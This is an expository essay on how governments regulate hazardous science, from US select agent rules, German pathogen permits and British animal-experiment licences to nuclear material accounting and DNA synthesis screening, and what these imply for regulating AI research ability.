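# How societies govern scientific expertise, dangerous materials and risky experiments, and what that implies for AI research ability

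## What a society can regulate in hazardous science

Hazardous science is research whose materials, methods or results could injure many people, through accident or misuse. Governments control parts of it by listing dangerous pathogens and nuclear materials, checking the backgrounds of people who want access to them, reviewing certain experiments before they begin, and limiting the transfer of some technical knowledge across borders. No country requires a general licence to be a skilled scientist. A student can become an expert microbiologist and need the state's permission only to use particular materials or run particular experiments.

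That arrangement developed around human scientists. AI models can now do scientific research too, and governments have to decide whether to leave research ability as unrestricted in models as they have in people. Research ability means the general capacity to form hypotheses, plan and interpret experiments, and solve new technical problems.

Much of the difficulty in regulating science comes from dual use, meaning that the same knowledge, tools or work can help or harm. *Dual-Use Threats*, Harris's chapter on the governance of biology, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, begins with a case from 2001. Australian researchers looking for a contraceptive to control mouse numbers unexpectedly produced a lethal mousepox virus, and their published paper showed how someone might construct a new and highly virulent pathogen. An inspection of the laboratory beforehand would have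 identified the work as pest control.

### What a rule can attach to

A rule about hazardous science can attach to any of six things.

- A person's skill, meaning what that person is able to do. Medical licensing attaches here, since a candidate must show enough competence to treat patients.
- A person's trustworthiness, which is a matter of honesty, reliability and intent. US officials run an FBI check on anyone seeking access to certain pathogens, in order, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* page puts it, to keep them from people "who might intend to misuse them".
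- A material, such as a pathogen or a quantity of enriched uranium. The US government regulates the possession, use and transfer of a list of pathogens and toxins, which it calls select agents.
- An experiment, whoever does it. Under the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research, which is work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in listed ways and could do serious harm to society.
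- The transfer of knowledge, by teaching, assisting, publishing or sending data. A know-how control is a legal limit on such transfers, and governments usually set it by subject, nationality or destination.
- The final harmful act. Laws against murder and poisoning apply to a biochemist as they do to anyone else.

Which of these a society regulates determines who bears the burden. A rule about skill burdens everyone who has the skill, nearly all of whom will never hurt anybody. A rule about the final act burdens only wrongdoers, but it protects people by deterrence, and when deterrence fails it comes too late for the victims. Most controls on hazardous science fall somewhere between these two, and in biology all of them have gaps, for reasons Harris explains. A small stock of a living agent can grow into a large one, so an inventory gives limited assurance. Most agents also occur in nature,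 where a technically proficient person can obtain them without a supplier. Equipment that only a few countries once held has spread to companies, universities and amateurs. Information moves through conversations, emails and conference posters as well as journals. Governments have responded by layering controls, so that someone who evades one may still face another.

### The tools

For each of the six things, a government can choose among several tools. A licence to practise gives a person who meets set conditions legal permission to do a kind of work, and the issuing authority can withdraw it for cause. Registration puts a laboratory or the holder of a material on an official record, sometimes only as a notification and sometimes as a condition of operating. Vetting is a check on a person before they get access, and in stricter systems it continues afterwards. In prior review, a committee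 or agency examines a plan before work starts and may demand changes or refuse permission. A funding condition applies only to those who accept the money. A prohibition forbids the activity. Liability applies after harm has occurred, and requires whoever caused it to pay compensation, or to face punishment if the conduct was criminal.

How well a tool works depends heavily on whether anyone can detect a breach. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons, but because biological agents also have peaceful uses, its drafters made purpose the test. States may not develop or hold agents of types and in quantities that lack a peaceful justification. The treaty has no meaningful mechanism for checking compliance, and after it was concluded the Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme until, by Harris's account, some 65,000 people worked in it. Many of them worked in facilities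 that also did civilian pharmaceutical and industrial research.

Regulatory tools also differ in legal force. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) describes American oversight of the life sciences as a mixture of federal law, federal guidance and self-governance. Only the select agent rules carry enforceable legal penalties. Most of the rest is guidance, which has no legal force of its own but becomes binding when an agency writes it into the terms of a grant. A university that ignores those terms can lose its funding. Self-governance covers professional best practice and institutions' internal policies.

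Privately funded research therefore falls largely outside federal oversight unless it involves a select agent. Some privately funded work is covered because of where it is done. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, applies its guidelines on genetic engineering to all such work at an institution, however it is funded, if the institution takes NIH money for any of it. A company with no federal grants can do the same experiment under its own policy. In May 2025 a presidential order told the White House science office to develop a strategy for research without federal funding. Earlier policies had not covered such research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The policy that followed in July 2026 is still mainly a funding condition, and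 in it the U.S. government acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American entities would take further legislation.

### Minimum competence and upper limits on ability

People use "skill-based regulation" to mean two opposite kinds of rule. A minimum-competence rule bars people with too little skill, while an upper limit on ability adds restrictions for high skill, regardless of how that skill is used.

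Suppose a surgeon gets an outstanding mark in an examination. Under a minimum-competence rule, the surgeon would be allowed to operate. Under an upper limit on ability, the same mark would bring new restrictions, perhaps a duty to report to the police or a ban on working unsupervised. The minimum-competence rule addresses the risk of bungling, which training cures. The upper limit addresses the risk that a very able person could do great damage on purpose or produce something that others misuse, and more training makes that risk worse. Candidates for a medical licence also want to show examiners everything they can do, whereas anyone facing an upper limit has a reason to underperform.

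Medical licensing sets a minimum level of competence, so it is a poor precedent for restricting very capable AI models. People who argue that states should license powerful models as they license doctors might mean that a model must prove itself good enough before it gives medical advice. Better models will pass such a test more easily. A proposal to restrict a model because it has become good at research needs a different justification.

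Both differ from a rule that affects skilled people only because they are usually the ones who want access to something dangerous. For example, virologists undergo more background checks than historians, but a virologist who never has access to a listed pathogen can avoid the federal checks.

### One scientist's permissions

Hannah Boyd is a fictional American microbiologist. She earns a doctorate, takes a research post at a university with NIH funding, and eventually works with a Tier 1 agent. The government gives that label to the select agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or other devastating effects, according to the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012).

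| Step | Does she need official permission? | Who decides | What the decision turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in microbiology | No | The university | Academic ability |
| Research post | No | The employer | Degrees, experience, references |
| Project with genetically modified microbes | For many projects, as a condition of NIH funding | The university's biosafety committee | The hazards of the experiment and how she will contain them |
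| Access to a select agent | Yes, by law | A federal department, after an FBI check | Criminal record, legal status, links to terrorism; suitable training |
| Access to a Tier 1 agent | Yes, a further approval | Her own institution | Honesty, reliability and judgement, then and afterwards |

The first two rows list no regulator. Employers decide what degree a microbiologist needs, typically a bachelor's and sometimes a doctorate. Certification is available in several specialties but typically not required, according to *Microbiologists*, a government guide to the occupation from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

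At the third step, the committee judges Boyd's project rather than Boyd herself, so she might need a new approval if she moved to another experiment. The present guidelines cover genetically engineered material. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed a replacement that would also cover unmodified agents that cause human disease, so committees would review more of the work in a career like hers. If her plans risked making an agent more dangerous in one of the ways listed in the July 2026 policy, she would face a separate federal review, however distinguished her record.

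The state first checks Boyd herself under the select agent rules. The FBI's security risk assessment is a records check for such things as serious criminal charges or convictions, unlawful drug use and a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces. It does not measure scientific ability. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, cleaners and maintenance workers who could reach the agent unescorted must pass the same check as the professor who runs the laboratory. One short clause in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* covers skill, requiring each person with access to have "the appropriate education, training, and/or experience". This sets a minimum level of competence, and only for people with access to the agent.

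Before she can work with the Tier 1 agent, her institution must make its own assessment of her suitability. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* recommends a "whole person" assessment that draws on work history, references, any criminal record and perhaps an interview. Reviewers may confirm her degrees with her universities and ask referees about her technical competence, but most of the suggested questions concern her character, including whether she is truthful, has sound judgement and could be coerced. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Security* rules require the institution to keep assessing her suitability after she gains access, and require her and her colleagues to report incidents or conditions that could affect it. This combination of initial and continuing assessment of whether a person can be trusted is called a personnel reliability programme.

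Boyd's obligations grew as she came closer to the agent. If she had stayed with harmless yeast, the last two rows of the table would never have applied to her, even if that work had won her a Nobel Prize. When she leaves the post, her institution ends her access, takes back her keys and notifies the government, but she keeps everything she has learned.

### AI models and research ability

An AI model is a computer program that acquires its abilities through training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules written by programmers. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, which make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and sufficiently powerful computers can run it.

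A developer can release a model's weights for anyone to download, or keep them on its own machines and let customers send requests over the internet, which is called hosted access. Hosted access lets the developer screen requests, refuse some of them, keep records and close accounts. Once other people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this for the copies they run, and it has no practical way to recall those copies.

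An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it search the web, write and run code, operate other programs, and take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. (Select agents, which are pathogens and toxins, are unrelated.) The same model can answer a single question in a chat window or run as a thousand agents at once. What an agent can affect depends on both the model and the tools and permissions people give it.

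A model with research ability can investigate a problem as well as recall facts about it. If a yeast culture failed, it could go beyond reciting the textbook causes to suggest which causes fit that failure, choose an experiment to tell them apart, interpret the result, and revise its explanation if the result contradicted it. In mathematics or software, the model can do the whole job on a computer. In biology, a technician or an automated laboratory working from the model's instructions still has to handle the yeast.

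This ability is dual use in the same way as Boyd's education, and officials have begun to treat it as a possible hazard. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could open new routes to making harmful pathogens, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). For now, officials are mostly observing. The July 2026 policy exempts purely computational biology from its prohibitions unless a listed foreign country, institution or individual takes part, and the White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

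In Boyd's case, the scientist, the pathogen and the experiment were separate, so it was easy to see which one each rule applied to. These categories blur with an AI model. Its skill is stored in a file that people can copy, sell or steal, as they might a material. A customer who gets help from a hosted model receives something close to a transfer of knowledge, and an agent that controls laboratory equipment is taking part in an experiment. A government could therefore restrict who may hold the weights, vet customers or forbid certain tasks, and none of these rules would have to depend on the model's general research ability. A rule that did depend on it would be an upper limit on ability, which Boyd never faced.

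## Licences to practise, and where research requires one

A licence to practise is a legal permission that the authorities can withdraw, which makes it different from the other credentials a scientist might hold. A degree records what somebody has learned. Hannah Boyd's doctorate gives her no legal permission to do anything, and her university would not cancel it if she later ran a careless laboratory. A certificate shows that a person has met a professional body's standard, but people without one can do the same work. A security clearance is a government's judgement that it can trust someone with secrets. Officials grant it without assessing whether the person is good at the job, and it gives access to information rather than entry to an occupation.

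### What licensing is for

Governments license doctors mainly because patients cannot judge them. Someone choosing a surgeon has no way to assess the surgeon's technique beforehand, and may not be able to afterwards either, since some patients recover despite bad treatment and others die despite good treatment. A licensing board judges for them by testing candidates against a minimum standard, and it can suspend doctors who later fall below it.

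This protection has drawbacks, because licensing keeps some people out of the occupation, which tends to raise fees, and members of the profession who help to set the standard gain from setting it high. The economist Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that certification would be better than licensing even in medicine, because patients could see who was qualified and still choose someone else. He gave more weight to licensing as a way to prevent harm to people who never hired the practitioner, such as when an incompetent doctor causes an epidemic.

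Governments license nuclear reactor operators because a serious mistake would harm people living nearby, who do not choose who sits at the controls. In the United States, a candidate must pass a written examination and an operating test before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission will issue a licence. The licence is for a particular plant and lasts six years, during which the operator must keep passing tests. Even a physicist who understands fission better than the operators may not take over the controls without a licence.

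In both occupations much of the danger comes from work done badly, and the examiners already know what good work looks like.

### Why this mostly misses research

The funding bodies, companies and other scientists who pay for and use research can usually judge its quality or hire someone who can, unlike a patient seeing a doctor. A biochemist's poor experiment usually wastes money or produces a misleading paper. If a study involves treating patients, the doctors who treat them already need medical licences.

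A licensing board would also struggle to write an examination for researchers. An examiner can check whether a reactor operator knows the correct response to a loss of cooling water, but nobody can mark an answer to a question that science has not settled. A board could test laboratory technique and knowledge of safety rules, but these are a small part of research ability. To assess the rest, it would have to rely on established scientists' opinions of newcomers, who sometimes succeed by showing that those scientists are wrong.

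The harm that most worries governments can come from research done well. The Australian mousepox team would have passed any reasonable licensing exam, and a terrorist with a doctorate might pass one too.

A microbiologist who handles a culture carelessly, however, can infect a colleague, who can infect people outside the laboratory, so an incompetent scientist could start Friedman's epidemic as easily as an incompetent doctor could. An animal in an experiment also depends on the experimenter's competence at least as much as a patient depends on a surgeon's. If licences exist to protect clients and bystanders from incompetence, one would expect them to be required for work with pathogens and animals. Britain does license people to experiment on animals, and Germany licenses people to work with pathogens.

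### Britain's licence for animal experiments

British law requires three licences before anyone carries out a scientific procedure on a living animal. The Home Office's *Research and testing using animals* lists one for the establishment where the work happens, one for the project, and a personal licence for each person who carries out procedures.

The *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* covers living vertebrates other than humans, and cephalopods such as octopuses. A procedure needs a licence if it is for science or education and may cause at least as much pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm as inserting a needle according to good veterinary practice. This threshold is low enough that an ordinary injection can reach it. A scientist who studies only fruit flies or cultured cells does not need this licence.

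The personal licence is also narrow. Under section 3 of the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986*, it covers only the kinds of procedure and animal it specifies, so a licence to take blood from mice does not permit surgery on fish. Applicants must first complete an accredited course for each species they want to work with, and another if they want to perform surgery, according to the University of Nottingham's *Personal Licences*. The licence also states where holders may work and under what supervision. The University of Cambridge tells its staff that they also need the project licence holder's consent to work under a project licence. Each establishment must name someone to ensure that staff are supervised until they have shown that they are competent.

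The Act exempts ordinary farming and veterinary practice. A vet who operates on a sick dog needs no licence under it, but would need one to perform the same operation for an experiment. The vet is equally skilled in both cases, but the Act covers the second because its purpose is scientific. The personal licence gives some assurance that the animal will not suffer through clumsiness. Officials judge separately whether the experiment is worth the suffering, weighing harm against benefit when they decide on the project licence.

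### Germany's permit for work with pathogens

Germany's Infection Protection Act requires a permit for anyone who wants to keep pathogens, work with them, pass them on, or move them across the border. According to Landkreis Gießen's *Beantragung einer Erlaubnis für Tätigkeiten mit Krankheitserregern nach § 44 IfSG* (2024), a district authority's guide for applicants, the law's definition of pathogens includes every microorganism that can reproduce and can cause an infection or transmissible disease in people. This covers salmonella as well as anthrax. In the United States, by contrast, federal officials check a scientist's background only for work with the much shorter list of select agents.

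Only a human being can hold the permit, according to Landkreis Marburg-Biedenkopf's *Tätigkeiten mit Krankheitserregern*, so a university or company cannot obtain one for its staff. The holder must also notify the authorities before starting specific work.

An applicant must have the required expertise and be reliable. Freie Hansestadt Bremen's *Hinweise zum Arbeiten mit Krankheitserregern nach dem Infektionsschutzgesetz (IfSG)* explains that applicants show expertise by submitting proof of a degree in medicine or in a natural science that included microbiology, and of at least two years' full-time work with pathogens. As evidence of reliability, anyone without an earlier permit has to request a criminal-record certificate, according to the application form in Universität Würzburg's *Taetigkeiten nach IfSG und TierSEV Genehmigungsantrag und Anzeige*. The authority must refuse a permit to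 an applicant who lacks the expertise or has proved unreliable for the work in question, and it can later withdraw a permit on the same grounds.

People who work under a permit holder's supervision don't need their own permit, so they can gain the two years of experience required to get one. If Boyd had trained in Germany, she would have spent her first years with pathogens under someone else's permit and applied for her own when she wanted to work independently. The law also exempts some other work, including certain routine quality-control tests. One part of the law does resemble a medical monopoly. According to a summary from Universität Göttingen, only doctors, dentists and vets can get permission to diagnose infections by testing for pathogens outside hospitals, although others may do the testing on their instructions.

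The German system combines a minimum-competence rule with a fairly light check on trustworthiness, and applies both to only one kind of work. Neither condition is stricter for more capable scientists. Two years of experience count the same for an excellent virologist as for a mediocre one, and a virologist who gives up laboratory work to model epidemics on a computer needs no permit.

States therefore do not license scientific ability in general, but some require a licence for certain everyday laboratory work. A British physiologist or a German bacteriologist, for example, may need personal permission from the state to do a large part of the job.

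### Laws that treat skill itself as a hazard

Few laws treat skill as the danger and set an upper limit on ability. One example comes from the popular legend that martial artists must register their hands as deadly weapons. Combat Sports Law's *Registering Your Hands As Deadly Weapons?* (2021) finds some basis for the story in only one American jurisdiction, the Pacific island of Guam.

The Guam Code Annotated's *Karate and Judo Experts* requires experts in karate, judo or a similar art to register with the Department of Revenue and Taxation. Experts include anyone who has completed one level of training and received a belt or other symbol of proficiency. Registration costs five dollars and never expires. Failure to register is a misdemeanour, though police officers and members of the armed forces are exempt. The Guam Compiler of Laws still listed the chapter in June 2026, immediately after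 the chapters on firearms and explosives.

Guam's law is an upper limit on ability, because skill alone creates the duty to register, but it is a very weak one. The department must register every expert who applies, even someone with a history of violence, and the chapter doesn't restrict training or teaching. The law's serious consequence comes only after a crime. A registered expert convicted of using the art in an assault is guilty of aggravated assault, so this part of the law punishes a harmful act, and does so more heavily when the offender is skilled. Read literally, the heavier penalty applies only to people who registered, which gives a violent expert a good reason not to register.

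Singapore's rules on penetration testing look more like a modern equivalent. Penetration testers break into a client's computer systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Using the same techniques without permission would be a crime. Singapore has required a licence to provide this service as a business since April 2022, under its Cybersecurity Act of 2018.

People do not need a licence to know how to break into computers, and employees do not need one to test their own company's systems. The regulator checks whether licence applicants, or the people who run their companies, are fit and proper, and considers matters such as convictions for dishonesty. The government's reasoning was similar to that behind medical licensing, since clients give testers deep access to their systems and cannot easily tell which testers deserve that access. A 2017 draft of the law would also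 have required some individual practitioners to hold licences, but the government dropped that requirement after consulting the public.

### The Maryland proposal to license biologists

The fullest proposal to license scientists is *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens* (Steinbruner, Harris and colleagues, 2007), from the University of Maryland. It describes a system for overseeing biological research that might have massively destructive consequences. The system would have covered company and government laboratories as well as universities, in every country. Its two main elements were national licensing of people and buildings, and independent review of each project before it began.

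Every scientist, student and technician who proposed to do research covered by the system would have needed a personnel licence, which had three conditions.

- Technical qualification, through an academic degree or experience on the job.
- Biosecurity training, so that the applicant understood how others might misuse the work and knew the national and international rules.
- A clean background, meaning nothing in the applicant's past, such as an earlier breach of biosafety rules, that made them unsuitable for the work.

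The licence would have lasted for up to five years, provided the holder filed annual reports and broke no related rules. Cleaners, secretaries and others who worked in the building but did none of the research would have needed a background check instead of a licence. The laboratory would have needed its own licence, valid for up to ten years, to show that it met safety and security standards.

Under the group's proposal, even a licensed scientist in a licensed laboratory would have needed approval for each project. A local committee would have reviewed most projects, including work that could make a fairly harmless agent more dangerous. A national authority would have reviewed riskier work on pathogens already recognised as potential weapons, and an international body would have reviewed the most dangerous projects, such as research on smallpox. Local and international reviewers would have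 had 45 days to decide, and national reviewers 60. Reviewers would have asked, for example, whether the scientists could reach the same result by another method, and whether anyone could easily use the findings to make a worse pathogen. To develop such questions, the group had about twenty scientists and security experts review five hypothetical projects.

The proposal relied mainly on peer review. Local committees would have considered the lead scientist's experience but given the most weight to the project's risks and benefits. The group wanted this review because it believed that no individual or team, "however competent, honorable, and patriotic", should decide alone on research that might endanger a large part of humanity. It worried less about terrorists than about well-meaning scientists who could not foresee where their work would lead. A licence offers little protection against unforeseen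 results. The mousepox team would certainly have qualified for one, although it might have made them more alert to misuse. Under a separate rule, a scientist whose local project produced unexpectedly dangerous results would have had to work with the national or international body on how to handle them.

Steinbruner and colleagues answered the objection that anyone planning an attack would evade the system. They argued that terrorist groups could not produce the underlying science in hiding and would have to take it, and the people trained in it, from legitimate laboratories. They added that a secret project is easier to notice when everyone else routinely discloses their work. These are reasonable arguments for disclosure and review, but they give less support to the personnel licence, because a background check can exclude people with a record of trouble but not someone who has never been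 caught.

The proposal to license biologists would have affected relatively few of them. A survey of journal articles from 2000 to mid-2005 found about 2,574 researchers and 310 facilities in the United States whose work the system would have covered, and more than four-fifths of those researchers would have dealt only with local committees. The system would have affected less than one per cent of American publications on bacteria, viruses and prions. These figures were rough, and the group acknowledged that the number of local projects in particular could be higher.

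#### Reception and outcome

Many scientists disliked the idea from the start. Steinbruner was used to "a strong negative reaction from scientists" when he promoted an early version at scientific and medical meetings, Brickley wrote in *Science police needed?*. Even voluntary limits on publishing dangerous results were drawing criticism. The American Society for Microbiology, which then had about 42,000 members, accepted that some experiments might need more oversight, but it wanted the government to provide this through the NIH guidelines, which are easier than regulations to change as technology advances. The Maryland group had objected in an earlier article, *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens* in Issues in Science and Technology, that the new requirements would then lose the force of law.

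Licensing did find some support. By the group's account, the British Medical Association called for biologists to be licensed in June 2005, the journal *Nature* did the same in an editorial the following month, and Gigi Kwik Gronvall of the Center for Biosecurity in Pittsburgh endorsed the idea several times. By 2007 the group thought its proposals seemed much less radical than when it began in 2001.

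No government adopted the system, and states never created the international body. The full version needed a treaty, which was unlikely after the United States rejected a binding agreement to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. The group also suggested a smaller step, making the NIH guidelines law for every relevant American laboratory, but this has not happened either. But the US government now requires review of dangerous experiments before they begin for some of the research it funds.

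German law already required expertise and reliability, two of the three conditions for the personnel licence, across a much wider range of microbiology. The Würzburg form asks applicants about permits granted before 2001 under an older epidemics law. German microbiologists have worked under personal permits for decades, so such permits are compatible with a working research system. The German example is weaker evidence that licensing would stop deliberate misuse, because the permit mainly guards against infection through incompetence and does not require the Maryland group's training in how research can be misused.

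## Rules on dangerous materials

Germany's permit system regulates the individual microbiologist first, while American law starts from a list of pathogens and toxins. Anyone in the United States who wants to hold something on the list must meet the same conditions, regardless of expertise. The American rules are fairly recent, and in 1995 a private citizen could still lawfully keep plague bacteria at home.

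### The origin of the select agent rules

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris ordered three vials of freeze-dried plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. Harris, an Ohio man, had trained in microbiology and had links to Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group. The collection told him that only an established laboratory could open an account, so he faxed an application on false letterhead that gave his home address, and the collection accepted it. The vials were shipped four days after he phoned in his order. While he waited, he called to complain about the delay, and his description of the experiments he was planning made the staff suspicious. They alerted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, and police later found the vials unopened in his car's glove compartment. No law prohibited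 him from having the bacteria, but he had lied to get them. *Pathogen security-help or hindrance?* (2015), a review from the CDC, reports that he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

A government review then found that federal rules restricted dangerous animal and plant pathogens, but that no equivalent rules covered those that infect people. Congress closed part of this gap in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which required the health department to list the most dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. From April 1997, any laboratory that sent or received a listed agent had to register with the CDC, but a laboratory that already had one, such as anthrax bacteria, did not have to register if it only stored it.

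That omission hampered investigators in 2001, after letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the strain in the letters, but the CDC's list was probably incomplete because it covered only laboratories that had transferred the bacteria since 1997. In October 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess any biological agent without a peaceful justification. It also barred some categories of people from possessing select agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended registration to everyone who possessed or used a select agent, authorised inspections and created a second list for threats to farming.

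### How the system works

Two agencies run the Federal Select Agent Program. The CDC handles agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture's inspection service handles those that threaten animals and plants. For the human list, officials consider how severe the disease is, how easily it spreads, and whether vaccines or treatments exist. For the agricultural list they also consider economic damage, so that list can include plant diseases harmless to people. The first list, in 1997, had 42 agents and toxins. Officials must review the lists at least every two years.

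A university that wants to study anthrax bacteria must first register, specifying the agent, the rooms and the planned work, and naming an official responsible for compliance. The registration lasts at most three years. Everyone with access to the bacteria must pass an FBI check.

The university then needs approval for the transfer, and the sender must also comply with the rules. The university must confirm receipt within two business days of the bacteria arriving, and must immediately report a parcel that is more than 48 hours late. These steps address the weakness Larry Wayne Harris exploited, since a supplier now relies on a government registration instead of a letterhead.

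While it holds the bacteria, the university must keep an inventory and admit inspectors, who check safety, security and records. It must report any theft, loss or release immediately and follow up in writing within seven days, even if someone later finds the missing material.

Hospital laboratories need an exemption because they cannot know in advance what a patient has. They may identify a select agent without being registered, but must notify the authorities and, within days, either destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered laboratory.

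Penalties depend on how serious the breach is. Officials can put an institution on a corrective action plan, or suspend or revoke its registration. The 2002 law allowed civil fines of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution, amounts that have since risen with inflation. Knowingly possessing a select agent without registration can lead to five years in prison.

### What the annual figures show

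In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions, just over half of them registered for Tier 1 agents. Inspectors made 196 visits. Institutions reported no thefts and nine losses. They recovered the material in one case, and the other eight were record-keeping errors. They also reported 273 releases, which include incidents where a worker may have been exposed, and none of these led to illness, death or spread outside the laboratory. The programme referred 14 security matters to the FBI but did not suspend or revoke any registrations. In 2025 it issued 164 final inspection reports, 88 per cent of them within its target of 30 business days, according to figures it released in June 2026.

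The 2024 figures are good evidence that the system functions. Inspectors visit most institutions in a given year, and laboratories report mishaps in large numbers even though doing so invites scrutiny. The figures provide much less evidence about whether the rules prevent attacks, because thefts of pathogens are so rare. Suppose that without the rules someone would steal a select agent once every ten years on average, and that the rules halve that rate. The chance of a decade without a theft would be about 61 per cent with the rules and 37 per cent without them, so such a decade would be only weak evidence that the rules worked.

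The count also includes only thefts that somebody notices. An insider could take a trace of a culture and leave every vial in place. Inspectors can also miss serious problems. In 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax bacteria from a sample that the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground had sent as dead. Investigators found that Dugway, which was registered and subject to inspection, had been making this mistake for more than a decade.

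The rules probably do most to stop outsiders, who can no longer order plague bacteria by fax. They also burden researchers. Over 400 facilities were registered at the end of 2012, but far fewer were in 2024. Laboratory mergers and the removal of agents from the list may explain some of the decline, but the burden of compliance may have contributed too. A few researchers destroyed their cultures rather than submit to FBI screening, according to *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism* in Issues in Science and Technology.

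### What makes a material controllable

To control a material, officials have to know who has it and be able to stop others from getting it. Four properties make this easier.

- Scarcity. If only a few places can supply the material, officials can control most of the supply by supervising those places.
- Countability. If the amount in a store changes only when someone adds or removes some, a shortfall reveals that material is missing.
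- Detectability. If instruments can find the material in a parcel or a building, inspectors do not have to trust the owner's records.
- Movement without copying. If the material leaves one place when it arrives at another, or disappears when someone uses it, a theft cannot create new supply. Someone who copies a computer file, such as an AI model's weights, leaves the owner with everything they had before.

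#### Nuclear material

The materials for nuclear weapons largely have all four properties. Uranium is common in rock, but less than one per cent of it is the type that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and increasing that share requires an enrichment plant. Plutonium must be made in a reactor and separated from the spent fuel. Neither material can reproduce, and both give off radiation, although shielding can hide it, especially uranium's.

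Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can therefore check a nuclear plant much as an auditor checks a bank. They compare what the plant should have with what it does have:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 35, it should have 105 left. If it measures 104.7, 0.3 kilograms is unaccounted for. The gap might be due to theft, measurement error or residue in the pipes, so inspectors check whether it is larger than normal error would explain. They also compare it with the amount needed for a bomb, which the IAEA puts at roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium.

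Material accounting works less well in large plants. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within one per cent has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors still know roughly how much could be missing, and they supplement the accounts with seals, cameras and more frequent checks.

#### Pathogens

The same calculation would be of little use for anthrax bacteria. A bacterium that divides every half hour has more than a million descendants after ten hours. A thief therefore needs only a speck, and the laboratory can regrow whatever it loses, so an inventory of vials can still be accurate after a theft. A vial of bacteria also looks like any other vial and emits no radiation that a scanner could detect.

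The select agent rules reflect this difference. For toxins, which are poisons made by living things and cannot multiply, the rules exempt anyone who holds less than a specified amount. There is no such threshold for living agents.

Pathogens are also less scarce than bomb materials. According to Issues in Science and Technology, smallpox is the only microbe with potential as a weapon that does not occur in nature. Anthrax infects African wildlife, for example, and many wild animals carry plague. The 2001 law therefore exempts agents in their natural surroundings, so a landowner does not break it by having plague-infected rodents on their land. Controls on laboratory stocks still force anyone who wants a dangerous strain to take the harder route of finding, isolating and growing it from nature, which requires skill.

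The United States lost track of some smallpox virus, even though smallpox should be the easiest pathogen to control. Vaccination eradicated the disease, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the virus. In 2014 a government scientist clearing out a storeroom in Maryland found vials of it from the 1950s that no inventory had included, and some still contained live virus.

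A list of agents can also become outdated. Elisa Harris points out that states developed fewer than two dozen agents for their weapons programmes during the Cold War, while genetic engineering now allows an almost unlimited number of modified organisms. Officials can list a modified organism only after they know that it exists or is possible.

### How DNA synthesis turns information into material

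DNA stores genetic instructions as a sequence of four chemical units, called nucleotides, which scientists write as letters. A researcher can send a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it back. Some laboratories can now make DNA themselves with benchtop machines. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes synthesis as the step at which a digital sequence becomes a physical molecule that can reproduce inside a living thing.

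DNA synthesis weakens any control that depends on a pathogen being scarce. Scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, which is where *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history. Researchers later reconstructed the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Neither project had to obtain the original virus from a supplier. Making a working virus still takes laboratory skill as well as DNA, so synthesis removes only one obstacle. The select agent rules also cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, even if that material is synthetic.

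Companies that sell DNA can screen orders before shipping them. In sequence screening, software compares an order with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and staff investigate any match. In customer screening, the company checks who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. Both are necessary, because a vaccine laboratory and a terrorist might order the same sequence. Customer screening would also guard against another buyer with a false letterhead.

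Suppliers began screening voluntarily in the 2000s, and their industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, set common standards. Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). Some of the others may screen without advertising it, and the largest suppliers fill far more orders than the smallest, so the share of orders that go unscreened could be much lower than the share of suppliers without publicly identifiable screening.

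A supplier that says it screens orders may also do it badly. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory placed orders that should have raised concern. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped the material, including 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test. This is fairly strong evidence against relying on companies' own assurances. Sequence screening is also based mostly on resemblance to known threats, so it may miss proteins designed with AI tools that work similarly but have less familiar sequences. Suppliers have updated their software in response, with mixed results.

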